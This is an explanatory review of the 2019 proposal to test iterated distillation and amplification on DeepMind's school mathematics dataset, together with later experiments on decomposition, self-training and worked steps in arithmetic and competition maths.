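# Learning to decompose high-school mathematics problems with iterated distillation and amplification

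## What the 2019 project proposed

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a method for training a machine-learning model on problems that are too hard for people to solve or mark. The model splits a hard problem into easier ones that it can already answer, and combines the results. It then trains on these combined answers until it can give them in one step, and the cycle repeats on harder problems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed testing it on high-school mathematics, to find out whether a model that learns to break problems up would do better than one that learns only from questions and their answers.

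The document is dated 3 July 2019 and was written by Owain Evans at the University of Oxford, William Saunders at the University of Toronto, and Andreas Stuhlmüller at Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide reasoning into small steps. Evans's publication list describes it as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where Evans then worked. Mathematics is the first of its three projects; the others concern imitating the internal steps of computer programs and varying the amount of computation from problem to problem. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller wrote that as of June 2019 they were not working on any of the three and hoped to find collaborators, so the document contains a design but no results.

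### How the scheme works

The proposal assumes that tasks fall into classes T0, T1, T2 and so on, each harder for people than the one before. A single model, M, begins with supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce supplied target outputs. It learns from solved examples to answer the easiest tasks, T0, directly. It learns from human demonstrations to break a task in Tn into a few tasks in Tn-1 whose answers are enough to solve it (decomposition), and then to combine those answers into an answer to the original task (aggregation). Evans and colleagues compare the T0 answers to the base case of a recursive algorithm and the demonstrations to its recursive step.

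Two steps then alternate:

- **Amplification.** M takes a task in T1, decomposes it, answers each of the T0 parts in a separate call (one run of the model on one input), and aggregates the answers.
- **Distillation.** M trains on the T1 tasks paired with the answers that amplification produced, until it can answer T1 tasks in a single call.

M can now do directly what it could previously do only by decomposition, so repeating the same two steps will take it from T1 to T2, and so on. In practice, the initial training would run alongside this loop rather than finish first.

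Decomposition could in principle solve the problems without any distillation, but the number of calls grows exponentially with depth. If every task splits into three, a task in T10 needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 calls on T0 tasks. With distillation at every level, it needs three calls on T9 tasks, plus the calls that decompose and aggregate. Evans and colleagues accept that one call cannot in general reproduce such a large tree of calls exactly, and hope for a useful approximation.

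The project's precedent is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which searches many possible continuations and trains its network to predict the results of the search. The rules of the game determine who won, but IDA has no equivalent check, so the quality of M's training answers at the higher levels depends entirely on the quality of its decompositions and of its answers at the levels below.

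That is a serious weakness where a referee is available, but the scheme is meant for cases where none is. Supervised learning needs someone to produce the right output, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) needs someone or something to score the model's output. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives designing a city's transit system and securing a large computer network as examples of tasks where people can do neither. A person may still be able to split defending a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction between the two, and may be able to say whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. IDA is an attempt to build a training signal for the whole task from those two abilities. School mathematics has answer keys, so it is only a stand-in for such tasks. Researchers can hide most of the answers during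 training, then use them to measure how well M did. Evans and colleagues liken this to a student working through a textbook with no solutions at the back.

The project depends on what its researchers call a strong assumption, that people can decompose every task in Tn into tasks in Tn-1. In his 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller argued that a tree of small questions can run any algorithm, so the approach fails on a problem only if people working in short, separate pieces cannot find the right algorithm. His example of a hard case was a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. Someone who reaches it has usually solved many simpler problems and built up concepts and rules of thumb. A crowd of people who each spend fifteen minutes on one fragment has no such background, and Stuhlmüller did not have a clear account of how to replace it. Christiano and colleagues make a weaker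 assumption, since they think a decomposition only has to help a little to give M something to learn from.

### The derivative example

Evans and colleagues illustrate decomposition with one problem. Given g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, find the derivative of f at x = 1. They split it as follows:

1. Write f as a polynomial in standard form. Answer: 3x³ + x² − 2x.
2. Differentiate f(x) = 3x³ + x² − 2x. Answer: 9x² + 2x − 2.
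3. Given f′(x) = 9x² + 2x − 2, compute f′(1). Answer: 9.

The first subproblem splits again, into substituting g, which gives x(x − 2) + 3x³, and expanding the result. The project does not sort these pieces into classes, but we can do so for illustration. Let T0 contain the single operations of substituting, expanding, differentiating a polynomial, and evaluating it at a point. Putting f into standard form is then a T1 task, and the whole problem belongs to T2. This fits the definition only loosely, because two of the three subproblems come from T0 and only one from T1. That is not a problem, because M can already do anything in the lower classes.

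The second subproblem contains the answer to the first, so M cannot write all three at the start. It has to get the answer to each one before writing the next. On that reading, M would train on the following material.

| Stage | M receives | M learns to output | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | An easy question, such as "h′(x) = 4x + 1. Compute h′(3)" | 13 | Solved examples |
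| Recursive step, decomposition | A problem like the one above, with any subanswers so far | The next subproblem | Demonstrations |
| Recursive step, aggregation | The problem with all its subanswers | The final answer | Demonstrations |
| Distillation to T1 | "g(y) = y − 2, f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³. Write f in standard form" | 3x³ + x² − 2x | M's own amplified answer |
| Distillation to T2 | The full problem | 9 | M's own amplified answer |

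The table has no row for amplification because M learns nothing during that step, which produces the last two targets. Aggregation is trivial in this problem because the answer to the third subproblem is also the answer to the whole problem. In the project's multiplication example, M splits 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7 and then has to add the two results.

Suppose M makes a sign error in the first subproblem in the table and returns 3x³ + x² + 2x. It differentiates this correctly to 9x² + 2x + 2, evaluates that correctly at 1, and gets 13. Distillation then trains M to give this wrong answer, and nothing in the scheme will flag the mistake.

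### The questions and the baseline

Evans and colleagues chose a dataset of problems that DeepMind researchers had released a few months earlier. For *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that generates mathematics questions as plain text, each with one short correct answer. They started from a national school curriculum for pupils up to age 16, left out geometry because it needs pictures, and added topics that test algebra. The questions come in 56 modules, one for each type of problem, such as solving a linear equation, differentiating a polynomial, listing prime factors or finding the probability of drawing certain letters from a bag. Each module has 2 million training questions.

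In most modules the program picks the answer first and works backwards to a question, because random questions tend to be useless. For example, two random linear equations rarely have whole-number solutions, and a long random product is zero if any factor is zero. The program also chains modules, using the result of one calculation in the next, as in "Let j = -5 - 28. Is j/6*(-14) a composite number?" Here j is −33 and the expression equals 77, which is 7 × 11, so the correct answer is True.

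The dataset has two kinds of test. Interpolation tests contain new questions of the types and sizes in the training set, and the generator guarantees that at most about 2% of them also appear in training. Extrapolation tests go beyond the training set, with larger numbers, more numbers to add, longer expressions or more letters drawn from the bag. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one character for character. Researchers still use these tests. *TANGO* (2026), a paper on a new neural-network architecture, evaluates its models on all 560,000 official interpolation questions and 150,000 extrapolation questions.

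Saxton and colleagues trained several networks to produce the text of an answer from the text of a question. The best was a 30-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models. Averaged over modules, it answered 76% of interpolation questions and 50% of extrapolation questions correctly. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one character at a time, scored at most 58% on interpolation and 43% on extrapolation. IDA would have to match or beat the Transformer's scores, which are the supervised baseline.

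For decomposition, the differences between question types matter more than the averages. The Transformer scored 90% or more on questions that required only adding and subtracting several numbers, and on those that required only multiplying and dividing. Its accuracy fell to around 50% when questions mixed all four operations with brackets. Harder answers cannot explain the drop, because Saxton and colleagues kept the distribution of answer values the same across these modules. They speculate that a network can work out a long sum more or less in parallel, but must find intermediate values first when an expression has nested brackets. Performance also suffered on evaluating polynomials and answering chained questions, which require intermediate values too.

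In extrapolation tests, the models could add and subtract larger numbers than they had met in training, but they failed completely when they had to add more numbers than they had met. They also made odd mistakes within the familiar range. Both the Transformer and a recurrent network could calculate 1 + 1 + … + 1 for up to six ones but answered 6 for seven ones, although they could correctly add seven assorted integers of up to three digits. Saxton and colleagues concluded that the models had learned fairly shallow tricks and were not carrying out a procedure step by step. They inferred this from patterns of error without looking inside the networks, but several separate errors support it. The conclusion is also consistent with the finding that one of the recurrent networks improved when the researchers gave it up to 16 extra steps of computation before it had to start its answer.

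These 2019 results come from a small network trained only on this dataset, so they provide little evidence about current language models. They did give Evans and colleagues a reason to expect decomposition to help, because amplification writes down exactly the intermediate values that the Transformer seemed unable to find. The same results suggest that distillation will be difficult, because a single call must again produce the answer without those values.

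### The proposed experiment

The first design choice is whether demonstrations of decomposition come from an algorithm or from people. The question generator builds hard questions out of simple ones, so an algorithm could decompose them by running the generator in reverse. Evans and colleagues suggest starting with the algorithm and moving on to people later, but they see problems with both. The pieces the generator yields may be too coarse or too fine to be good training material. People probably do not usually solve problems in the way that would make the most useful decompositions, so researchers would first have to find out which decompositions help and then train experts to write them.

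Starting with the algorithm is sensible, but it limits what the experiment can test. If a program can already decompose every question and solve the parts, a neural network trained by IDA is unlikely to do better than the program, as the authors point out. They propose the experiment to learn about IDA and do not expect record scores. The experiment also doesn't test the strong assumption, because a question that a computer assembled from parts can always be decomposed. The authors prefer natural-language problems to formal proofs because natural-language problems have no obvious decomposition and so are more like problems in science or everyday reasoning. But generated questions vary little in wording, as Saxton and colleagues acknowledge about their own dataset. An experiment of this kind could show whether a model can learn to decompose problems and whether it can then learn from the answers,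 but not whether people can decompose the problems IDA is meant for.

The project has two goals, and a model could reach either without the other. The first is to beat the supervised baseline's accuracy by having M continue to decompose problems at test time, using several calls for each question. Evans and colleagues expect the largest gains on extrapolation, since a problem larger than any in training may still break into pieces of a familiar size. The second goal is to do without most labels. M would start from a small number of correct answers, bootstrap by amplification and distillation, and end up answering in a single call about as well as a model trained on the full labelled set. Christiano and colleagues had pursued only this second goal. It is more directly relevant to tasks whose answers nobody can grade, while the first would matter to anyone who wants a better solver and can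 accept the extra computation.

Evans and colleagues name three baselines that do not use amplification. The simplest is the supervised baseline already described. A second uses the same decomposition data as IDA but trains the model to produce the decomposition and the answer in a single output. This comparison is the most informative of the three because, if IDA beat only the supervised baseline, the improvement might come entirely from the extra information in the decompositions rather than from separate calls or repeated cycles.

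It also resembles a later and very common way to train language models, on worked steps that lead up to an answer. However, the 2019 text does not specify whether the decomposition should come before the answer, and the model can use the decomposition while answering only if it comes first. IDA differs from both methods because it handles each subproblem in a separate call to the model. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) draws the same contrast for later language models. It compares writing steps in one continuous text with answering subquestions in separate contexts, where the rest of the original question cannot bias each answer.

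The third baseline trains a model to translate the question into input for a symbolic mathematics program such as SymPy, which then does the calculation. Later work suggests that this baseline would be hard to beat on these questions. *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) tested a similar approach on the same dataset. A plain Transformer scored 76.4% on interpolation and 50.5% on extrapolation, almost exactly the 2019 figures. Adding a symbolic library raised the scores to 87.9% and 73.4%, and a modified Transformer with the library scored 88.5% and 77.3%. The combined systems had somewhat more parameters, but that hardly explains a gain of 23 points on extrapolation. An IDA model that improved extrapolation from 50% to 65% would have beaten the supervised baseline but scored below both combined systems.

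Evans and colleagues ask how the amplified model, the distilled model answering in one call, and the supervised baseline compare at test time, both on extrapolation and on questions unlike those in training. They want to know how close a distilled model that starts from few labels can come to the baseline. Other questions are which decomposition strategies work best, whether people can supply them, and which subproblems M should practise on, since the mix it receives will differ from the mix in any test. They also ask how amplification compares with other ways of using more computation on a hard problem, such as a recurrent network that controls how long it runs. Without that comparison, better results from amplification than from a single call might show only that more computation helps.

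Finally, Evans and colleagues ask how robust the amplified model is to noise in its training data and approximation errors in the network, and whether some decompositions are more robust to mistakes than others. Errors matter because they compound across subproblems. If a problem splits into three subproblems and M gets each right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 73% of the time, which is below the baseline's 76%. M would need about 91% accuracy on each subproblem to match the baseline, even if it never decomposed a problem wrongly.

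## Experiments in which a model learns from its own answers

When Evans and colleagues wrote their proposal in 2019, they knew of only one published implementation of IDA, the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Those experiments showed that, on five puzzles that split neatly into smaller puzzles, a model could progress from easy problems to hard ones without an answer key for the hard ones. Later experiments got similar results in arithmetic and also show where the process fails.

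### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues gave two networks the work that the 2019 proposal assigns to a single model. One network, X, answers questions in a single call. The other, H′, chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and it learns to do this by imitating a decomposer called H. The letter stands for a human expert, but in the experiments H was a hand-coded algorithm. Four processes run in parallel:

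1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. It puts subquestions to X one after another and then gives a final answer, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. H′ trains to predict those decisions.
3. H′ takes over H's role on many more questions, again with X's help, and the system records each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs of questions and answers.

H′ reduces the burden on H, since a person could not decompose every question X needs for practice. At first X answers at random. Some questions are so simple that H can answer them without X, by looking up basic facts about the puzzle, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too.

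One of the five tasks was permutation powering. A permutation σ is a shuffle of the numbers from 1 to 64, and σᵏ(x) is where x ends up after applying the shuffle k times. H can look up only the result of one shuffle, σ(x). For larger powers it uses the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra shuffle if the power is odd. To find σ⁵(x), H asks X for σ²(x) and gets y, asks X for σ²(y) and gets z, then looks up σ(z). The other tasks were finding the value of a variable at the end of a chain of assignments, adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest path through a graph, and finding which tree in a forest contains a given point.

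The puzzles started at size 8 and grew whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training set, until they reached size 64. Amplification produced those answers, so this rule did not need an answer key either.

On all five tasks X did nearly as well as a model trained on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. OpenAI had aimed only to match that model. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while IDA needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, and 7,000 for permutation powering. IDA used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning, because H′ and X each had to run between three and ten times to produce an answer for X to learn.

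The saving in examples would probably be much smaller in mathematics. Halving an exponent is a single rule, so a network can learn it from a few thousand demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more. They also listed other simplifications. A program did the decomposing, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether people could do it. X learned by imitation, but they would expect to train it by reward for many real applications. The practice questions already covered every subquestion that H would ask, and the designers of a mathematics project would have to arrange this themselves. Evans and colleagues noted as a further limitation that each puzzle had its own freshly trained model and split into smaller puzzles of the same kind. The derivative problem splits into different kinds of work, and one model would have to learn them all.

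### How errors accumulate

In the 2018 experiments, looking up a single shuffle always gave the correct result. Suppose X had to do each lookup itself and was right 99% of the time. Working out σ³²(x) one shuffle at a time takes 32 lookups, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the answer is right about 72% of the time (0.99³²).

Distillation shortens the chain, since H′ now needs only two answers from X, both about σ¹⁶. If X gets each right 99% of the time, the final answer is right 98% of the time. But X learned σ¹⁶ from answers built out of σ⁸, and learned σ⁸ from answers built out of σ⁴. If it copied those answers, mistakes included, the error rate would roughly double at each level and accuracy on σ³² would be back at 72%. Distillation therefore reduces the accumulated error only if X becomes more accurate than the answers it trains on. This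 can happen when the mistakes are scattered, because a network may find it easier to learn the rule behind most of the answers than to memorise the exceptions, but not when the mistakes follow a pattern that the network can also learn.

Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, though it kept catching up. Richard Möhn adapted their code to study the effect of unreliable overseers. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (2020), Möhn reported that X instead learned to be more reliable than the amplified system that supervised it. Möhn called this encouraging, but the model was tiny, the tasks were easy, and mistakes in the set-up had made some of the other results useless.

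Christiano and colleagues also took steps to keep training stable. They produced new training answers with an average of X's weights over about 1,000 batches of training instead of the latest weights. This smooths out errors that come and go between updates, but it can't remove an error that X makes consistently. H also returned a question mark when the subanswers contradicted each other. For example, if X proposed a first step on a shortest path that was not connected to the starting point, H would return a question mark instead of a wrong distance. School mathematics offers similar checks, such as substituting a solution back into an equation, but not for every type of question.

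### What a single call can learn

Distillation can fail even if every training answer is correct, because the model can't always learn to produce the answer in one call. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. To compute 384 × 19, a model can split it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, split those again until it reaches products it knows, and add the results to get 5,700 + 1,596 = 7,296. Distillation then trains it to produce 7,296 in one call.

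They warn that a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers this way even from correct answers, and that IDA makes learning harder because the model trains on its own answers. A more general limit is that one call can only approximate a very large tree of calls. AlphaZero plays very well with an approximation of its search, but multiplication requires an exact answer.

Four-digit numbers are far below this general limit, since multiplying two of them takes only 16 single-digit products. Yet Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found that a two-layer Transformer trained on questions and answers got fewer than 1% of such problems right. A 12-layer model did no better. The same two-layer network reached 100% when its training examples initially included written working, which the researchers gradually removed. The small network therefore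 had enough capacity for the calculation, but did not learn it from questions and answers alone.

The failed network got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but not those in the middle, which depend on many products and carries. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that multiply a long number by a single digit, which learn the outer digits first and then work inwards. When Bai and colleagues examined the successful network, they found that its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. In effect, the network solved a small tree of subproblems in one call. Direct training also reached 99% once they added a second training target, the running total from which each digit is computed.

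*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the method of gradually removing the written steps. With this method, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. With direct training, the same model scored 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones. Deng and colleagues cite a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, that scored 95% on four-digit numbers after direct training. At 11 digits, GPT-2 Small still needed some of its written steps. The method was also less successful on grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, scored 51% on these after the steps were removed, compared with 38% after direct training and 68% when it wrote out the steps.

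These results suggest that distillation in IDA might fail, because the 2019 project describes training on only questions and final answers. They do not show that it would, since the direct baselines trained on numbers of one length, whereas an IDA model would already have learned to multiply shorter numbers. An experimenter could also include the decomposition in the training examples at first and gradually remove it, as Deng and colleagues did with written working.

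Small changes in format can matter as much as the training method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a model with 4.8 million parameters learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 89% accuracy, without writing out intermediate steps, when the digits had spaces between them. Without the spaces, its accuracy was 1%. Researchers who tried only one format could easily blame distillation for a failure caused by the format.

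Aggregation can also be too large a step for a model. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a model with about 10.6 million parameters wrote out the partial products of a multiplication correctly and then had to add as many as nine of them at once. It scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, for example, it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model could add two numbers almost perfectly, so splitting the final sum into two-number additions might have solved the problem.

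### Training on longer and longer sums

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, ran a training loop very close to IDA on addition. They started with a language model of 582 million parameters that could hardly add single digits. Using computer-generated examples with up to six digits, they taught it to give sums directly and to take one step of the addition method children learn at school. For 148 + 125, the last digits add up to 13, so the model writes down 3 and is left with 14 + 12 + 1. It can then answer this smaller problem directly, get 27, and append the 3 to get 273.

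After this training, the model could take the written step on seven-digit numbers almost perfectly, but its direct answers to such sums were still poor. From then on it received no correct answers. It used written steps to reduce longer sums to sums it could already do, trained to give the full answers directly, and moved on to numbers one digit longer. This is amplification followed by distillation, with a single subproblem at each step. It is harder for the model than the 2019 proposal in one respect, because the model had to extend the method beyond six digits by itself, whereas the proposal includes demonstrations of how to decompose problems at every level.

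Two checks kept most wrong answers out of the training data. The model simplified each problem five times, guessed the rest of the sum after each simplification, and took the majority answer, so a mistake in the fourth step would spoil only the last two guesses. It also solved a + b and b + a separately, and the system discarded the problem if the answers differed. The final model added numbers of up to 29 digits in one call with at least 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 88% at 30 digits and 2% at 34.

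The loop broke down at the 29-digit stage. Zhang and Parkes attribute this to "error avalanching", in which each version of the model learns the mistakes of the last and adds its own. They suggest that the loop might have gone further with a larger model or a stricter check. A smaller model, with 300 million parameters, needed correct answers for up to eight digits, and its loop stopped after 24.

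Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a 14-million-parameter model without breaking problems into subproblems. The model answers problems slightly larger than any it has trained on, trains on those answers, and moves on to larger problems. The method depends on the model being able to extrapolate a little in each round. The researchers compared training on all the answers with training on answers filtered by length or majority vote. The length filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because the model often went wrong by leaving out digits or steps. For majority voting, they trained several models from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which most or all of them agreed.

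| Task | Largest problems with correct answers | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units written first | 16 digits | None | Near-perfect up to 100 digits |
| Addition, normal order | 10 digits | None | Collapsed after a few rounds |
| Addition, normal order | 10 digits | Length | Over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | None | 13.7% on 6 × 6 digits |
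| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | Length and voting | Near-perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | None | Collapsed |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | Voting | Successful up to 30 moves |

Addition is easier with the units first because each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. In the normal order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts in the units column. Multiplication depended most on the filters. On problems with five and six digits, the models' answers were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that at least four out of five models agreed on were correct. In the mazes, voting worked about as well as an outside check that each move was legal and that the path ended in the right place.

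The multiplication model still wrote out its partial products at test time, so its success does not show that a model can distil multiplication into a direct answer. Lee and colleagues note that without written steps, the model extrapolated too poorly for self-training to work. They think gradually removing the steps might solve this, but they did not test it.

They also measured how much error the process could tolerate by adding wrong answers to the training data for units-first addition. Performance held up to a certain level of error and collapsed beyond it, and that level was higher in later rounds. Wrong answers that resembled the model's usual mistakes, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random numbers. This supports the idea that errors with a pattern are more dangerous than scattered ones. Voting is also vulnerable to patterned errors, since it can't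 remove a mistake that most of the models share.

To improve from its own answers, a model must also be right often enough at the start. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested self-training without access to correct answers on logic puzzles about groups of people. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight. The accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters barely rose, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while that of a model with 4 billion rose by 31.2% relative to its starting level. The paper estimates that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its own judgements do more good than harm.

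*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-training with and without subproblems, which is the comparison most relevant to IDA. One version builds the answer to a long sum from blocks that the model can already add. When no digit carries between blocks, for example, it can find 1234 + 5321 by adding 12 + 53 and 34 + 21, then joining 65 and 55 to make 6555. The other version answers the long sum directly and uses the length filter from Lee and colleagues. The block version reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. The direct version gained at most one digit, even when the numbers grew by only one digit per round. From ten digits onwards, most of its training answers were wrong, and a length filter can't detect a wrong sum that has the right number of digits.

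That result is much worse than the 70 digits Lee and colleagues reached by direct self-training with the same kind of filter, so the success of direct self-training probably depends heavily on the model and its initial training. Building answers from blocks is less sensitive to these factors because the model does not have to extrapolate. But it needs a correct way to split the problem and join the results, which is obvious for addition and much less so for most school mathematics.

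## Experiments that train on worked steps or subquestions

A model that solves a problem by solving its parts has to learn how to split problems, and the 2019 proposal relied on demonstrations to teach this. People might have to write many of these demonstrations, so it matters how many a model needs and how much more it gains from them than from ordinary training on questions and answers.

### Ought's experiments in 2019

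William Saunders joined Ought in May 2019 and led its machine-learning work. In an update that October, Ought described two attempts to teach decomposition to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One attempt used questions that need several web searches, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. GPT-2 split each question into subquestions, and the system looked these up on Google and combined the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought gave no score for a model that answered directly, so this figure does not show whether splitting the questions helped.

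The other attempt used estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in a frog of a certain species. In the demonstration, a person asks for the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divides the first by the second. On questions held back from training, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This measure is harsh, since dividing the frog's mass by a cell's mass would work just as well but would not count as a match. GPT-2 could learn from the demonstrations only when they followed a rigid format. Ought called both results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

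Neither system trained on its own combined answers, so neither tested distillation. Mathematics word problems appeared only in a study of how a model's prediction error falls as it gets more demonstrations. Each halving of the error takes k times as many demonstrations, where k is a constant. If k were 10, cutting the error to a quarter would take 100 times as many. Ought did not publish k for word problems or say how many the model solved.

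Ought was also running experiments with people, in which participants broke tasks into smaller tasks. In March 2019, four months before the mathematics proposal came out, it switched to having them break down the evaluation of answers instead. For example, participants would decide which of two proposed lists of all the nouns in a sentence was better, rather than write the list themselves.

Ought gave several reasons for the change. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that ability from small subtasks, as long as someone can tell good answers from bad ones. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with sudoku. Interesting tasks had also needed enormous trees of subtasks. Ought could have let experts answer for whole branches and an opponent choose which branches to examine, but that is already close to evaluating answers.

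The remaining reason was that a demonstration shows a model what to do but not how bad a given departure from it is, which matters when training a model that can't copy perfectly. In the derivative problem, 9x² + 2x + 2 differs by one character from the correct 9x² + 2x − 2. By most measures of similarity it is nearly right, but a judge would mark it wrong.

Evaluation was also difficult. In Ought's experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to work out which of two experts was telling the truth about a longer album review. The judge could ask follow-up questions, which other judges settled in the same way. One tree of questions ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without reaching an answer. Participants and staff both found it hard to think of good ways to break questions down. This casts some doubt on the assumption that people can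 decompose every task, although school algebra, unlike album reviews, has standard methods.

The October update mentions the mathematics project only as something other researchers might want to take on. Three web searches found no published run of the project as Evans and colleagues described it. Someone may have tried it without publishing, but the available evidence comes from experiments that share only parts of its design.

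### Long division from 200 demonstrations

*Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (Recchia, 2021), which used the same dataset, taught a model to find the remainder when one number is divided by another. Saxton and colleagues' Transformer had scored just under 40% on these questions after 2 million examples. Recchia trained GPT-Neo, an existing language model with 125 million parameters, on 200 examples.

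Each training example showed a complete long division as a series of actions on a grid like a pupil's squared paper. A script generated the examples, though a person could have produced the same actions by pointing and typing. The actions were writing a symbol in a square, looking at a square, and clearing the scratch area. The script could also insert a comment that left the grid unchanged, such as a note that one digit was larger than another. Recchia compared four versions of the training examples and tested each model on two sets of 500 new questions.

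| Content of the 200 examples | Official interpolation test | Test drawn from the training files |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Writing | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Writing and looking | 60.2% | 66.8% |
| Writing, looking and comments | 81.8% | 85.4% |

Two hundred bare answers are far too few to learn division from, so the low score in the first row is no surprise. The second row shows that worked steps can be useless too. To start dividing 1862 by 16, the model has to compare 16 with 18, the first two digits of 1862. A record of the written work does not show which digits were compared, but the looking actions do, so the model can learn several simple patterns instead of one obscure one. A decomposition that seems complete to a mathematician may therefore still contain steps too large for a model to learn.

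The comparison with the 2019 score is less controlled than the comparison between formats, because GPT-Neo was about four times as large as the 2019 Transformer and had already trained on general text. Recchia also labelled the position of every character in the question. During testing, a script corrected the model whenever the symbol it reported reading from a square differed from the one it had written there. This gave the model a reliable external memory, which was useful because a full demonstration could be longer than the text it could process at once. Recchia also cites a 400-million-parameter model that reached about 60% by training directly on a very large number of generated questions, so a larger model can close part of the gap without demonstrations.

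The best model got 91 of the 500 interpolation questions wrong. In 69 of these, the first mistake was a copying error, including 44 where the working was perfect but the model miscopied the result into the last line. Without those 44 errors, it would have scored 90.6%. Most of the wrong answers thus had little to do with knowing how to divide, and software that passes results from one step to the next could prevent some of them.

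Recchia's experiment is close to the 2019 baseline in which a model writes the decomposition and the answer in a single output. The experiment covers only one of the dataset's 56 question types and leaves out the extrapolation tests, where Evans and colleagues expected decomposition to help most.

### Written solutions to competition problems

Training on worked steps helped much less with harder problems in a study from the same year. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a full written solution. They trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on an equal mix of final answers and full solutions. When it answered directly, it solved 6.9% of the test problems, compared with 6.3% for a model trained on answers alone, a difference of about 30 problems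 out of 5,000.

When the first model wrote out a solution before answering, its score fell to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an early mistake leads to more mistakes in the text that follows. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in another test they gave a 700-million-parameter model the entire correct solution except for the final answer, and it still got only about 40% of the answers right.

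Recchia's model was less than a tenth the size of the larger GPT-2 model, yet it benefited greatly from worked steps. The difference in results is probably due to the kind of steps involved. Long division is a single procedure that breaks down into tiny steps, while competition solutions use many different methods and are written for people who can fill in the gaps. A model that can't carry out the individual steps will not benefit from seeing them written out.

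### One continuous text or separate calls

In both of these experiments, the model wrote its steps in one continuous text, with access to the whole question. In IDA, each call is given only its own subproblem, so the last call in the derivative problem is never given f or g.

When a model writes a solution as one continuous text, an early error can mislead it in every later step, but the original question is still there, so a capable model may notice the contradiction and go back. In a separate call, the model may lack the information to do that. In the derivative problem, for example, the second call could not catch a sign error made in the first because its input doesn't include the definition of g. A separate call also can't restore a condition that the decomposition left out, such as a requirement that x be positive. However, irrelevant parts of the question can't distract the model in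 a separate call, and an error in one branch doesn't affect how it solves the others.

A model can write worked steps in a single call, but the text grows with every step and may become too long for the model. Separate calls for subquestions can stay short, and some can run at the same time. This works for 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in the multiplication example, which do not depend on each other, but the three parts of the derivative problem have to run in order. However, each call must restate the information it needs, and splitting the problem and combining the answers takes further calls.

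Separate subproblems are easier to check than lines in a worked solution, which often make sense only in context. Each subproblem is a complete question with a short answer, so a symbolic mathematics program or a second run of the model can check that answer without the rest of the solution. However, checking every subanswer does not show that the decomposition was right, since a model can correctly solve the wrong subproblems.

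The research group EleutherAI tried both arrangements with GPT-3 in a blog post on factored cognition. It put a few worked examples before each question rather than training the model. For the continuous version, GPT-3 had to evaluate expressions with brackets, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. It got 66% of the simplest ones right when it wrote out the steps and 15% when it answered directly. EleutherAI also padded the direct questions with blank spaces, which gave the model as much computation as the written steps did. Accuracy was then 14%, so the improvement came from the intermediate values, not the extra computation.

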